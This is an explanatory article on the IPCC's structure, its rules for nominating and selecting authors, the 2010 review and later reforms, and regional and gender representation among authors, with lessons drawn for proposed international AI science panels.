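# How the IPCC chooses its authors, what critics say, and what AI science panels can learn from it

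## What is the IPCC, and why do people want one for AI?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 governments that has scientists assess the published research on climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Every five to eight years it produces a full set of reports on how the climate is changing, what the changes do to people and nature, and how countries could cut emissions. Governments rely on these assessment reports in climate negotiations. The first set, in 1990, gave them a common basis for the talks that led to the 1992 UN climate convention. Since 2023, people who want governments to have reliable facts about artificial intelligence have often named the IPCC as a model. How good a model it is depends largely on who picks its scientists and who has final approval over what they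 write.

The IPCC does no research of its own. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) defines an assessment as a process in which independent experts review and synthesise the existing knowledge that policymakers need for a decision. (The council, an organisation of national science academies, was reviewing the IPCC at the request of the UN and the IPCC itself.) IPCC authors read thousands of papers, judge what the evidence shows overall, and state how sure they are in a fixed vocabulary, in which "extremely likely" means a probability above 95 per cent. The IPCC (2021) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that authors may set out the probable consequences of a choice but do not tell a government which choice to make.

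### The working parts

The "panel" in the IPCC's name refers to its member governments, not the scientists. Each government has a Focal Point, the office through which it deals with the IPCC, and sends delegates to a plenary session at least once a year. The plenary sets the budget, agrees the outline of every report and elects the scientific leadership. Hannah Hughes, who has studied the organisation since 2008, estimates in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that roughly 120 governments attend and about 40 take an active part.

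The plenary works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up all the others. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the current set of reports should appear. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that wanted the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out after a UN review of climate action in 2028. The session also ended without a budget. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 in early December, but not on the timetable.

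Governments elect the IPCC's scientific leaders, who form its Bureau. The IPCC says the Bureau has 34 members, while Hughes says 40. They are the IPCC's chair and vice-chairs and the heads of its three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways of cutting emissions. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their emissions. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and six to eight vice-chairs. These co-chairs and vice-chairs form the group's own Bureau, which chooses the group's authors, mostly from people nominated by governments and accredited outside organisations.

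Small staffs do most of the daily work. A secretariat of about 15 people in Geneva organises meetings and manages the money, including a trust fund that pays for travel by delegates and experts from poorer countries. It has no direct part in producing the reports. Each working group has a technical support unit of five to ten people who coordinate the authors, write guidance for them and hold them to deadlines. The government of the developed-country co-chair normally funds and hosts the unit. Hughes argues that this has allowed the host institution's scientific outlook and research networks to dominate the finished report, though in more recent cycles the other co-chair has also had some support.

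The arrangement also exposes a working group to one country's politics. In 2025 NASA ended the contract for Working Group III's support unit, and the American government stopped attending plenaries, nominating authors and paying contributions. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that there is no formal procedure for this because the IPCC is not a treaty, so a government leaves by ceasing to take part. The United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history.

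The authors are volunteers. Two coordinating lead authors, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run each chapter team. Lead authors write the chapter's sections and share responsibility for its content with the coordinating lead authors. Both can ask contributing authors for text, graphs or data on a narrow point, which the lead authors then work into the draft, according to a description that the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, circulated with a call for nominations. Each chapter also has at least two review editors, who write none of it but make sure the authors deal properly with every substantial comment from outside reviewers. They have limited power to enforce this because the lead authors have the final say over their chapter.

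### From outline to published summary

Working Group I's part of the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) was typical, except that the pandemic began partway through. Experts met in Addis Ababa in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it that September. The IPCC called for nominations on 15 September and closed the list six weeks later. At the end of January 2018 the Bureaus picked 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors, from 64 countries by the IPCC's count. Outside experts reviewed the authors' first draft between April and June 2019, and experts and governments reviewed the second between March and June 2020. Governments received the final draft in May 2021 and had until 20 June to comment on the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Delegates went through that summary line by line with the authors,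 in the IPCC's first online approval session, and finished on 6 August 2021, according to the IPCC's chronology. The work took a little over four years from outline to approval. The authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments, and the report cited over 14,000 publications, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible*.

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that governments give line-by-line "approval" only to the summary. The long chapters underneath receive "acceptance", which means governments endorse each chapter as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without negotiating its text.

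### Credibility and legitimacy

Thirty eminent climatologists could write a decent report much faster than the IPCC does, but the IPCC has to satisfy two audiences. Other experts must find its reports sound, and governments with opposed interests must accept that nobody rigged them. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, called these requirements credibility and legitimacy, the terms most writers on scientific panels now use. Information is credible if people judge it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. A process is legitimate if people see it as unbiased and fair, with room for their own values, concerns and circumstances. Different audiences judge both differently. Few ministers can check a climate model, so they rely on substitutes such as who took part and which organisation stands behind the work.

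Cash and colleagues add a third quality, salience, which means that the information bears on a decision somebody faces and arrives in time for it. In their account, a report that falls below the threshold for any one of the three qualities tends to go unused, however well it does on the others.

Designing a panel to improve one quality can weaken another. If the organisers exclude politicians, sceptics and scientists from outside the mainstream, they protect the science from interference, and experts may trust the result more, but the people excluded have a reason to call the process unfair. If the organisers let everyone in and give governments a say over the wording, governments are more likely to accept the conclusions, but experts may suspect that the conclusions are a political bargain. The IPCC's line-by-line approval carries this risk.

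The two do not always conflict. Scientists from developing countries may know things that a team from Europe and North America would miss, and in that case including them makes the report both fairer and better. Developing countries complained that the IPCC's first assessment had too few of their scientists, and some resisted accepting the report. The IPCC's first chair, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, took their side, saying that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Those governments were unlikely to find a report credible unless they first saw it as legitimate.

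The IPCC was less successful with its scenarios, the storylines about future population, technology and energy use on which many climate projections rest. Girod and colleagues (2009) found that the IPCC had tried to accommodate many conflicting views for the sake of legitimacy, and had ended up with many complicated storylines. They argued that a smaller, simpler set would have been more credible and useful, but would have excluded less typical viewpoints. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) cites this as one of very few studies of what the trade-off means in practice. Its own evidence is also thin, consisting of two workshops and eight interviews with people who had worked on biodiversity panels. Cash and colleagues drew mainly on case studies of water management, farming research, fisheries and weather forecasting. There is therefore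 decent reason to think these tensions are real, but little evidence of how large they are or where the best balance lies for a new panel.

### The calls for an "IPCC for AI"

Experts in several fields, including AI, have looked to the IPCC. The closest copy is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which people in the field have called the IPCC of biodiversity. Like the IPCC, it adopted credibility, relevance and legitimacy as aims. Negotiators of a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution have also studied the IPCC. Hughes wrote her report for people designing a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them.

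Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known proposal for an AI equivalent in the *Financial Times* in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where its main risks lie, and that they should gain one before they "charge head first into over-regulating". It proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would report regularly on which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and where, and what they might be able to do in three years.

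The IPCC appealed to the two men mostly because it does no primary research and makes no policy proposals. They thought an AI panel with the same limits would be cheap to run and free of the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. They also saw that much of the leading work in AI, unlike in climate science, happens inside companies. They hoped a trusted panel would create an expectation that firms report to it, even before any law required them to. If firms withheld information, the panel would rely on what was public.

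The IPCC that Suleyman and Schmidt described has little to do with governments. They wanted a panel of computer scientists and researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and called the IPCC's output independent. Yet in the real IPCC, governments elect the leaders, agree the outlines, put forward most of the authors and bargain over the summaries. Hughes treats this involvement as a large part of why the reports have influence. An official who has reviewed a draft and sat through its approval has learned the subject and has some stake in the result, so she advises the designers of new panels to involve the people who will have to act on the findings. She acknowledges that, as a result, climate politics now reaches into every part of the IPCC's work. In effect, Suleyman and Schmidt asked for the IPCC's credibility without the government involvement that gives it legitimacy.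 That may be reasonable for AI, but it is a different institution. The two bodies that now assess AI internationally, a 40-member UN panel and the separate International AI Safety Report, have each had to decide how far to involve governments.

Others objected to the model itself. When Schmidt repeated the idea at a forum in Washington, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, replied that it would be a "historic mistake". CEI senior fellow James Broughel argued in *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that critics had long faulted the IPCC for dwelling on risks and playing down uncertainties and good news. He added that official statements from such bodies press scientists into an artificial consensus and marginalise sceptics. His colleague Jessica Melugin objected that global regulation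 rarely achieves its goals, and gave the IPCC as an example of failure. Her objection doesn't apply to the proposal, because the IPCC regulates nothing and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel that would stay out of policy.

Broughel's criticism is harder to dismiss, although it names no particular report or finding. The InterAcademy Council looked into a similar complaint in 2010, after errors were found in the Fourth Assessment Report, including a notorious one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. It found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some claims for which there was little evidence, and had made others too vague to refute easily. This is fair support for the charge about uncertainty, but only for one working group's summary. It does not extend to the IPCC's main conclusions, which the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had checked and found unaffected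 by the errors. The council's review is less helpful on groupthink, because it examined the IPCC's procedures and did not try to settle whether consensus-building distorts science in general. The council judged the assessment process successful overall, but it also found that the IPCC had no stated criteria for choosing its authors, and that even scientists and officials who took part understood several stages of the process poorly.

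## How does the IPCC nominate and choose its authors?

The IPCC fills its chapter teams in two stages. Governments and outside organisations nominate several thousand people, and then the Bureau of each working group chooses who will write that group's report. The rules for both stages take up little more than a page of Appendix A to the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the IPCC's rulebook for preparing reports. Governments last rewrote the rules in 2011, after an outside review found them inadequate, and were arguing about them again in 2026.

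### The rules, step by step

Nominations open only once governments have agreed the outline of a report, since nominators need to know what the chapters will cover. The co-chairs of the working group then issue a call for nominations with the secretariat's help. Under section 4.3.1 of the appendix, in the version that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, nominations may come from governments, the working group Bureaux and "participating organisations", which are the UN agencies, other intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations that the IPCC admits as observers. The InterAcademy Council counted 80 participating organisations in 2010.

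Each government responds through its Focal Point, which is responsible for keeping an up-to-date list of national experts. The appendix has no rule on how a Focal Point should decide whom to list. Some pass on every application they receive, while others make their own selection first. If there are too few names, Bureau members should work with the Focal Points in their own region to find more, so that developing countries, developed countries and "economies in transition" (mostly former communist states) are all appropriately represented. The secretariat keeps the resulting lists, which any member government can consult.

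Under section 4.3.2, the working group's Bureau chooses the authors. Governments may give it "general guidance and review" when the working group meets in session, but the section doesn't provide for a vote on individual names. The Bureau may also pick experts nobody nominated if they are "known through their publications and works". This matters most to scientists whose governments nominate badly or not at all. When the United States stopped nominating authors in 2025, the rules still allowed American scientists to join the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7) if an observer organisation nominated them or a Bureau knew their work.

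When it chooses coordinating lead authors and lead authors, the Bureau must aim for a group that reflects:

- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
- geography, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries;
- a mixture of people who have worked on IPCC reports before and people who have not;
- gender balance.

These aims apply to a team and give a Bureau little help in choosing between two people. The appendix does not rank them, set a minimum publication record or explain what to do when the best-qualified candidates for a chapter are all men from Europe. Its only number is a low minimum for members from developing countries, which a team of fifteen could meet with one such member. For chapters about a particular region, the IPCC should make every effort to recruit experts from that region, but should also include outsiders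 who can contribute something essential.

After the Bureau selects the authors, the secretariat tells governments and observers who will work on each chapter. The Bureau also reports to the plenary on how it ran the selection and how far it achieved the aims. Governments can criticise the result, but the teams are already in place by then, and the appendix contains no procedure for governments to reverse the selection.

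The four aims do not cover contributing authors or review editors. Chapter teams recruit the contributing authors, many hundreds of them in a full assessment, and have no duty to balance them by region or gender. The Bureau that picks the other authors also picks the review editors, and one of the editors on a chapter is normally a member of that Bureau. Under a separate passage, the editors should reflect a balance of countries and views.

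### One scientist's route onto a chapter team

Suppose a hydrologist at a university in Nairobi decided in early April 2025 that she wanted to write for AR7's report on impacts and adaptation. She would have had until 17 April, when the call closed. According to a guide for applicants from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), she would have needed to read the outline that governments had approved, find a chapter that matched her research, complete every field of the Working Group II nomination form, and attach a CV in English of no more than four pages. To try for Working Group III as well, she would have needed a second application.

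She could not send this to the IPCC herself, because the secretariat does not take applications from individuals. The recommended route was through Kenya's Focal Point, which had set its own deadline of 14 April. If the Focal Point did not reply, she could also approach an observer organisation, since the IPCC allows more than one nomination for the same person. The Partnership, itself an observer, offered to help applicants who could find no one else to nominate them. If she had been a Kenyan living in Germany, she could have tried the Focal Points of both countries.

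She also had to decide which role to apply for. Applicants not chosen as coordinating lead authors are still considered for lead author, and the Bureau may approach lead author applicants about the more senior role.

Her file then went to the Bureau of Working Group II with those of the other nominees. For AR6, its last completed full assessment, the IPCC chose 743 coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations, or 26 per cent, according to an IPCC factsheet. In her round, AR7, it chose 664 people from a pool of nearly 4,000, or about 17 per cent, according to the Climate Centre's *Red Cross Red Crescent joins author line-up for IPCC’s 7th global assessment* (2025).

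Her own chance of success differs somewhat from both percentages. The AR6 figure covers only nominations that reached the IPCC, so it leaves out anyone whose national Focal Point turned them down. But a scientist can be nominated more than once, by applying to two working groups or using two nominators. If the IPCC counted these nominations separately, it chose more than 26 per cent of the people nominated. The Bureau also selects authors as a team, and a Kenyan woman with no IPCC experience would help it with three of its four aims. Her prospects would depend partly on how many other African hydrologists had applied for the same chapter.

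The Partnership advised scientists from developing countries that peer-reviewed publications on the chapter's subject were among the most important things the Bureau would look for in a CV. Reports, national or regional assessments, and Indigenous and local knowledge also counted. This advice is sensible, but section 4.3.2 contains no such criterion. The Partnership's list of selection criteria also included a background in groups that use the reports, such as city planners and civil society organisations. Appendix A has such a criterion only for the scoping meetings that draft a report's outline.

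The IPCC announced its choices in mid-August, about six weeks later than the Partnership had told applicants to expect. If it chose the hydrologist, she would work unpaid and attend four week-long meetings in person and regular meetings online. A coordinating lead author could expect two and a half to three months of work spread over three years, and a review editor 15 to 20 days a year. If the IPCC didn't choose her, it would still encourage her to review the drafts.

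### What the 2010 review found

The present rules date from the aftermath of two controversies that hit the IPCC in one winter. First, someone released emails, without permission, between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere, many of whom had worked on IPCC reports. Critics took the emails as proof that the scientists had misrepresented data. Then, in early 2010, errors came to light in the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4). The most notorious was a statement that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the current rate of retreat continued. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, commissioned the InterAcademy Council's review.

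The glacier error had more to do with reviewing than with the choice of authors. The authors had relied on a 2005 report from WWF, a conservation group, which no journal had peer-reviewed. One reviewer noticed that the next sentence contradicted the claim by giving the glaciers an area of 100,000 square kilometres in the year they were supposed to be gone. "Missed to clarify this one," the writing team noted. Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The team replied that it could not get the papers. The review editors did not insist, and the error went into print. The council blamed the authors and review editors for how they had handled the comments, and did not blame the Bureau for choosing them. But it was reviewing all the IPCC's procedures, and it concluded that author selection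 needed fixing too.

Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the council's twelve-member committee, which had about four months to do its work. The committee questioned IPCC and UN officials and scientists with differing opinions of the IPCC, and met with experts in Brazil, China and the United States. It also sent a questionnaire to government representatives, IPCC leaders, critics and supporters, and put it online for anyone to answer. More than 400 people contributed, but they were not a representative sample, and the council did not count how many people made each complaint about selection. Its findings are strongest where it could check them against the rules or the author lists.

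The IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors. For AR4, some co-chairs made up their own, weighing scientific excellence, geography, gender, age, viewpoint and the ability to work in a team. The people who wrote to the council generally approved of the resulting teams, but few knew why some scientists were chosen over others, and many thought the criteria arbitrary. The council feared that this lack of transparency would lead people to suspect bias and have less confidence in the reports, however good the authors were.

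The council slightly overstated its case. Under the appendix then in force, which the IPCC (2008) had amended two years earlier, Bureaux already had to aim for a range of views, expertise and geography, and the same minimum for developing countries already applied. The appendix had no standard for judging individuals and no requirement to explain the outcome.

The council reported that few of AR4's lead authors on regional chapters came from outside the region they were assessing, and that five of the seven chapters had no more than one contributing author from outside. Since some of the leading experts on a region live elsewhere, the council thought this restriction sometimes deprived chapters of expertise, but it gave no example of such a chapter. It did not connect the restriction to the glacier error, which appeared in the chapter on Asia.

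In the most serious and least documented charge, scientists from developing countries told the council that some of their Focal Points did not nominate the best people who volunteered, either because the Focal Points did not know who those people were or because politics counted for more than qualifications. Some of the complaints came from scientists who had wanted a nomination and had not received one, and the council identified no country and described no case. The charge still deserves to be taken seriously, because respondents from rich and poor countries suggested widening the pool by consulting national academies, learned societies and universities. These respondents included government representatives, who had no personal disappointment to influence them. The rules also allowed what the scientists described, because each government could nominate whomever it liked.

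### What the IPCC changed in 2011

Governments considered the council's recommendations at four plenary sessions between October 2010 and June 2012. They adopted the new Appendix A at the third, in Kampala in November 2011, and left much of the selection process in the 2008 text unchanged.

| | 2008 text | 2011 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments, observer organisations, Bureaux | No change |
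| Who chooses | The working group's Bureau | No change |
| Experts whom nobody nominated | The Bureau may pick them | No change |
| Aims for a team | Range of views, expertise and geography | The same, plus a mix of new and experienced authors, and gender balance |
| Authors from developing countries | At least one, normally two or more | No change |
| Regional chapters | No rule | Every effort to recruit from the region; outsiders where their contribution is essential |
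| Account to governments | The secretariat announces the names | The Bureau also reports on the process and on how far it met the aims |

The rule on regional chapters follows the council's recommendation almost word for word. The duty to report addresses the complaint about opacity for governments, but it does not give rejected applicants a right to an explanation. The council had also asked for a formal set of criteria and processes for choosing authors, but governments responded only with a longer list of aims for the team. Each Bureau still decided how to weigh a publication record against geography, or a newcomer against a veteran.

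The complaint about Focal Points led to no change, and the 2011 passage on nominations is nearly identical to the one from 2008. Governments did not require their Focal Points to consult academies, publish the names of applicants or give reasons for turning people down. Perhaps this is unsurprising, since the governments writing the rules would have had to accept those limits themselves. The main safeguard is still the Bureau's freedom to choose people who are not on the lists, but this only helps scientists whom someone on the Bureau has heard of. The Bureau is least likely to have heard of the researchers the council had in mind, who are little known and from poorer countries. Scientists can also get around a bad Focal Point by going through an observer organisation, but only if they know that these organisations exist.

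Governments also left the Bureau in charge of choosing review editors. The council had pointed out that review could not be truly independent while the co-chairs responsible for a report also chose the people overseeing its review. It suggested that a small group outside the writing process or an international scientific body choose them. The new appendix instead raised the normal number of editors per chapter from two to between two and four.

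The revision came too late to affect most of the author teams for the Fifth Assessment Report. Working Group I sent its first draft to reviewers on 16 December 2011, less than a month after the Kampala session. The Sixth Assessment Report was the first full assessment for which the Bureaux chose authors under the revised text.

Author selection was a small part of the overhaul. The IPCC's summary of its response also lists an Executive Committee to make decisions between plenaries, a protocol for correcting errors, new guidance on describing uncertainty, a communications strategy, and a limit of one term in the same office for the chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs. Governments rejected the council's proposal for an elected executive director and kept the head of the secretariat an appointed official.

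### The conflict of interest policy

The IPCC adopted a conflict of interest policy in May and November 2011, during the same overhaul. In June 2012 it agreed on how a committee would apply the policy. Experts declare their interests on a disclosure form. The IPCC presents the policy as one of its protections against special interests, alongside balanced author teams and repeated rounds of review. It revised an annex to the policy in 2016 and again in 2024.

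Bureau members still disagree about how the policy should work. An IPCC (2026) background paper for governments records their discussion in February 2026, much of which was about when would-be authors should submit the form. Sonia Seneviratne and Robert Vautard, both climate scientists on the Bureau, favoured asking for it at nomination. They argued that each choice of author depends on the others, so a conflict of interest that surfaces after the Bureau has assembled a team is extremely disruptive. Bureau members had submitted their own forms at nomination.

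Saudi Arabia and several Bureau members, including Ladislaus Chang'a and Noureddine Yassaa, objected that collecting forms from thousands of nominees was impractical. They also thought Bureaux might disqualify people early because of the sector they worked in, regardless of merit, and that the extra step would most burden applicants from developing countries. Chang'a, Yassaa and others proposed putting clear guidance in the call for nominations and collecting the forms later. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, added that requiring the form early implies that exclusion is the only remedy, while requiring it later allows for other remedies.

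The compromise would take little effort, and it would let applicants with an obvious conflict withdraw. It would not help with nominees who misjudge whether they have a conflict, who are the most likely to break up a team that has already been chosen.

Timing may matter less than what happens after somebody declares an interest. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, called for clarity on what happens next. She and Seneviratne complained that working groups differ so much in practice that they treat people in similar positions unequally. Skea reported a clear consensus in the Bureau that the process needs more guidance.

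### Amendments since 2011, and the arguments of 2026

Governments have amended Appendix A twice since Kampala, and neither amendment changed how authors are selected. In June 2012 they invited observer organisations to encourage experts to take part in the second round of review, and in October 2013 they changed the deadlines in the protocol for correcting errors. The title page of the current text (IPCC, 2013) lists no later amendment. The IPCC's chronology also lists a 2015 decision on the size of the Bureau under Appendix A, but this looks like a mistake, because the rules on the Bureau's size are in Appendix C. The 2011 wording therefore governed the selection of authors for both AR6 and AR7.

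The IPCC's principles call for a review of the rules at least every five years. The pandemic disrupted the review due in 2020, and governments returned to the subject in Bangkok in March 2026. One of the topics was which Bureau chooses the authors. Appendix A gives the task to the Bureau of each working group, but the terms of reference of the full IPCC Bureau, a much larger body, can be read as giving it to all the members collectively. Skea told colleagues that there had been confusion about this during the current cycle. Another Bureau member, Malak Nory, saw no contradiction, because in her reading the working group's Bureau selects the authors and the full Bureau then reviews and agrees to the selection. Outsiders have been confused too. The InterAcademy Partnership told applicants that "the IPCC Bureau" would choose, while the IPCC says in its factsheet that the Bureau of the relevant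 working group does.

Nineteen governments sent in proposals, which the IPCC (2026) collated during the session. Russia called the selection for AR7 unbalanced and wanted unconditional priority for experts nominated by governments. Kenya asked for clearer criteria that every working group would apply in the same way, with more weight for under-represented regions, particularly Africa. Finland wanted nominees to be able to understand why they were or were not selected. Japan accepted that extra criteria might be useful as guidance but opposed making them binding because it thought this would complicate the process. India warned against aiming selection too narrowly at early-career researchers from the Global South. Saudi Arabia thought the existing rules were coherent and did not need amending.

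Russia's proposal would change the most. Government nomination is currently one of several ways to become an author, and a Bureau can correct for a Focal Point that nominates poorly. If government nominees had unconditional priority, the Bureau could choose an expert whom a government had passed over only after running out of government nominees. This would make the complaint that developing-country scientists made in 2010 even harder to address. Kenya's and Finland's proposals were closer to what the council had recommended, though clearer criteria would still leave Focal Points free to decide whom to nominate.

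Governments in Bangkok postponed the review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026). Any new rules will come too late for the original AR7 teams, which the Bureaux had chosen the previous summer.

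## Do scientists from rich countries dominate the IPCC?

The teams that the Bureaux chose in 2025 to write AR7 are more evenly divided between rich and poor countries than those of any earlier full assessment. Half of the authors are citizens of the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The old complaint that rich countries dominate is now fairly weak if it refers to the number of authors, but stronger if it refers to their influence. In the two assessments before AR7, scientists from a few rich countries held more than their share of the senior posts and drafted much of the text that ministers read. They also tended to have more time, money and library access for the work.

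### Counting the authors

*How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), an analysis for Carbon Brief, counts the people who wrote the six completed assessments. About 100 people from some 20 countries wrote the first, which came out in 1990. Only 11 per cent of them worked in the Global South. Eight were women, none of whom worked on the physical science report. By AR6, completed in 2023, the authors came from 87 countries and 38 per cent worked in the Global South. The North's share fell mainly because the American share dropped from almost 30 per cent to about 10 per cent. The early figures are approximate because the secretariat kept no proper records for the first three assessments.

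*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counts more than 660 authors for AR7, of whom 280, or 42 per cent, work at institutions in the Global South.

By the IPCC's own count, 51 per cent of AR7 authors come from developing countries or economies in transition. That combined category includes Russia, which Tandon treats as part of Europe and therefore of the North. The IPCC used the same category when it announced the AR6 authors.

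| Share of authors | First assessment | AR5 | AR6 | AR7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the Global South (Tandon) | 11% | – | 38% | 42% |
| From developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC) | – | 37% | 44% | 51% |
| Women | about 8% | 21% | 33% | 46% |

Tandon's figures for AR6 and AR7 suggest that the South gained four points, but she changed her definition between the two articles. In 2023 she counted all of Asia as South, including Japan, and all of Oceania as North. In 2025 she moved Japan to the North and the Pacific islands to the South. Japan has two of the institutions that have supplied the most IPCC authors, and the Pacific islands have none, so under the newer definition the South's AR6 figure would probably be lower and its gain more than four points.

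The even split in AR7 is by citizenship, while the 42 per cent is based on where people work. About 50 more authors are citizens of southern countries than work in them. Of the 59 authors who work in the UK, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Some authors have moved the other way. Thirteen work at Saudi institutions, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five are Saudi citizens.

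Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst and lead author on AR6's mitigation report, is an example of how an author can count as southern by citizenship and northern by workplace. She was born in Algeria, has French and Algerian citizenship, and lives in Paris. When she applied through France, the French Focal Point warned her that the competition would be "extremely tough" and advised her to apply through Algeria instead, with French support. That application succeeded, and the IPCC's records list her citizenship as Algerian and her country as France.

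Counting authors by citizenship is probably the better way to tell whether a chapter on African farming has anyone with experience of Africa. If the concern is instead that some authors lack the salaries, libraries and colleagues that others take for granted, counting by workplace is better.

Places are also spread unevenly within the North and within the South, which neither figure shows. The UK has 59 authors on AR7, the United States 55, Australia 34, Germany 32 and China 29. Africa as a whole has about 70, while Europe has more than 200. Tandon lists 19 institutions with at least five authors each, and the University of Cape Town, with ten, is the only African university among them. The poorest countries have gained least. In AR6, countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 per cent of authors, so much of the South's progress up to then had come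 from better-off countries such as Brazil and China.

The share of southern authors also varies by subject. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, has consistently had the smallest share, including in AR7. Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, has the largest share in AR7. Just under 52 per cent of its authors are women.

### What the American withdrawal changed

The American government's break with the IPCC reduced the number of American authors less than one might expect, because universities took over nominating them. In March 2025 ten universities and research institutes, all already IPCC observers, founded the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that they did so soon after the government decided to skip a plenary in China. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society,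 hosts the alliance.

*The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the alliance nominated 282 people for AR7 and that the IPCC chose 63 American scientists. Tandon counts 55, perhaps because this figure leaves out Americans who work abroad. The equivalent number in AR6 was 74, so the US share of all authors fell from about 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the UK now has the most authors. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives a total of more than 70, but this includes committee members as well as authors and review editors.

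The bigger change was in which Americans took part. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, has supplied more IPCC authors than any other institution in the world. It had eight on AR6 and has one on AR7, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. The alliance could nominate government scientists but could not protect them from their employer. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who chairs the alliance, told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number of federal scientists willing to put their names forward "dropped precipitously".

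Some of the South's gain in AR7 may reflect this American loss. If all 19 places the United States has lost since AR6 went to scientists working in the South, the southern share would have been about 39 per cent without them, instead of 42. The American withdrawal therefore directly added at most about three percentage points, and probably less, since some of those places must have gone to Europeans and Australians.

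In the longer run, the loss of American money could harm scientists from developing countries more than American ones. The State Department used to pay for American authors' travel, and the alliance and several philanthropies have stepped in. Authors from developing countries rely on the IPCC's trust fund, which depends on voluntary contributions from governments. The United States gave about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as Germany, the next-largest donor, and nothing in 2025. In October 2025 the IPCC warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions, Carbon Brief reported. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter in which authors working on AR7 also warned of a funding crunch. The 2027 budget allows the work to continue but does not replace the American contribution.

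### Senior posts and summary drafting

Two or three members can decide what a chapter says even when the team is diverse. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) examined both the makeup of author teams and influence within them. It compared AR5 and AR6 authors by gender, region and seniority, and drew on interviews with people who had worked inside the IPCC, including co-chairs, Focal Points, support unit staff and many chapter authors. The teams had become more diverse on every measure between the two assessments, which fits the IPCC's own figures. But the improvement was smaller in senior roles, where European men still held far more than their share of positions, according to *What does diversity mean for IPCC?*, a summary by Örebro University, the researchers' own institution. In AR6, women made up 40 per cent of Working Group II's authors but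 only 27 per cent of Working Group I's.

One interviewee described how a working group had filled its teams. Its members first voted for the candidates with the best scientific qualifications. The technical support unit then proposed more names to improve the balance of regions and backgrounds. These two rounds filled perhaps 80 per cent of the places, and the rest went to people from disciplines that were still missing. On this account, balance comes mostly from correcting an initial choice that favours people with strong publication records. Each working group has its own practice, so others may choose differently.

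The interviewees disagreed about what diversity is for. One thought that half a dozen well-chosen white European men could write a very good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact" because nobody would see it as representative. Others thought a wider range of people improved the substance, or that joining a chapter team helped scientists from poorer countries build careers and networks. Including scientists from poorer countries on the author list may be enough to make governments accept the report, but those scientists can improve it only if they affect what it says.

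The interviews have limits as evidence. Nearly everyone Standring and Lidskog interviewed had a role in the IPCC, so they heard little from scientists whose governments never nominated them. Their interviewees also had much more experience of Working Groups I and II than of Working Group III.

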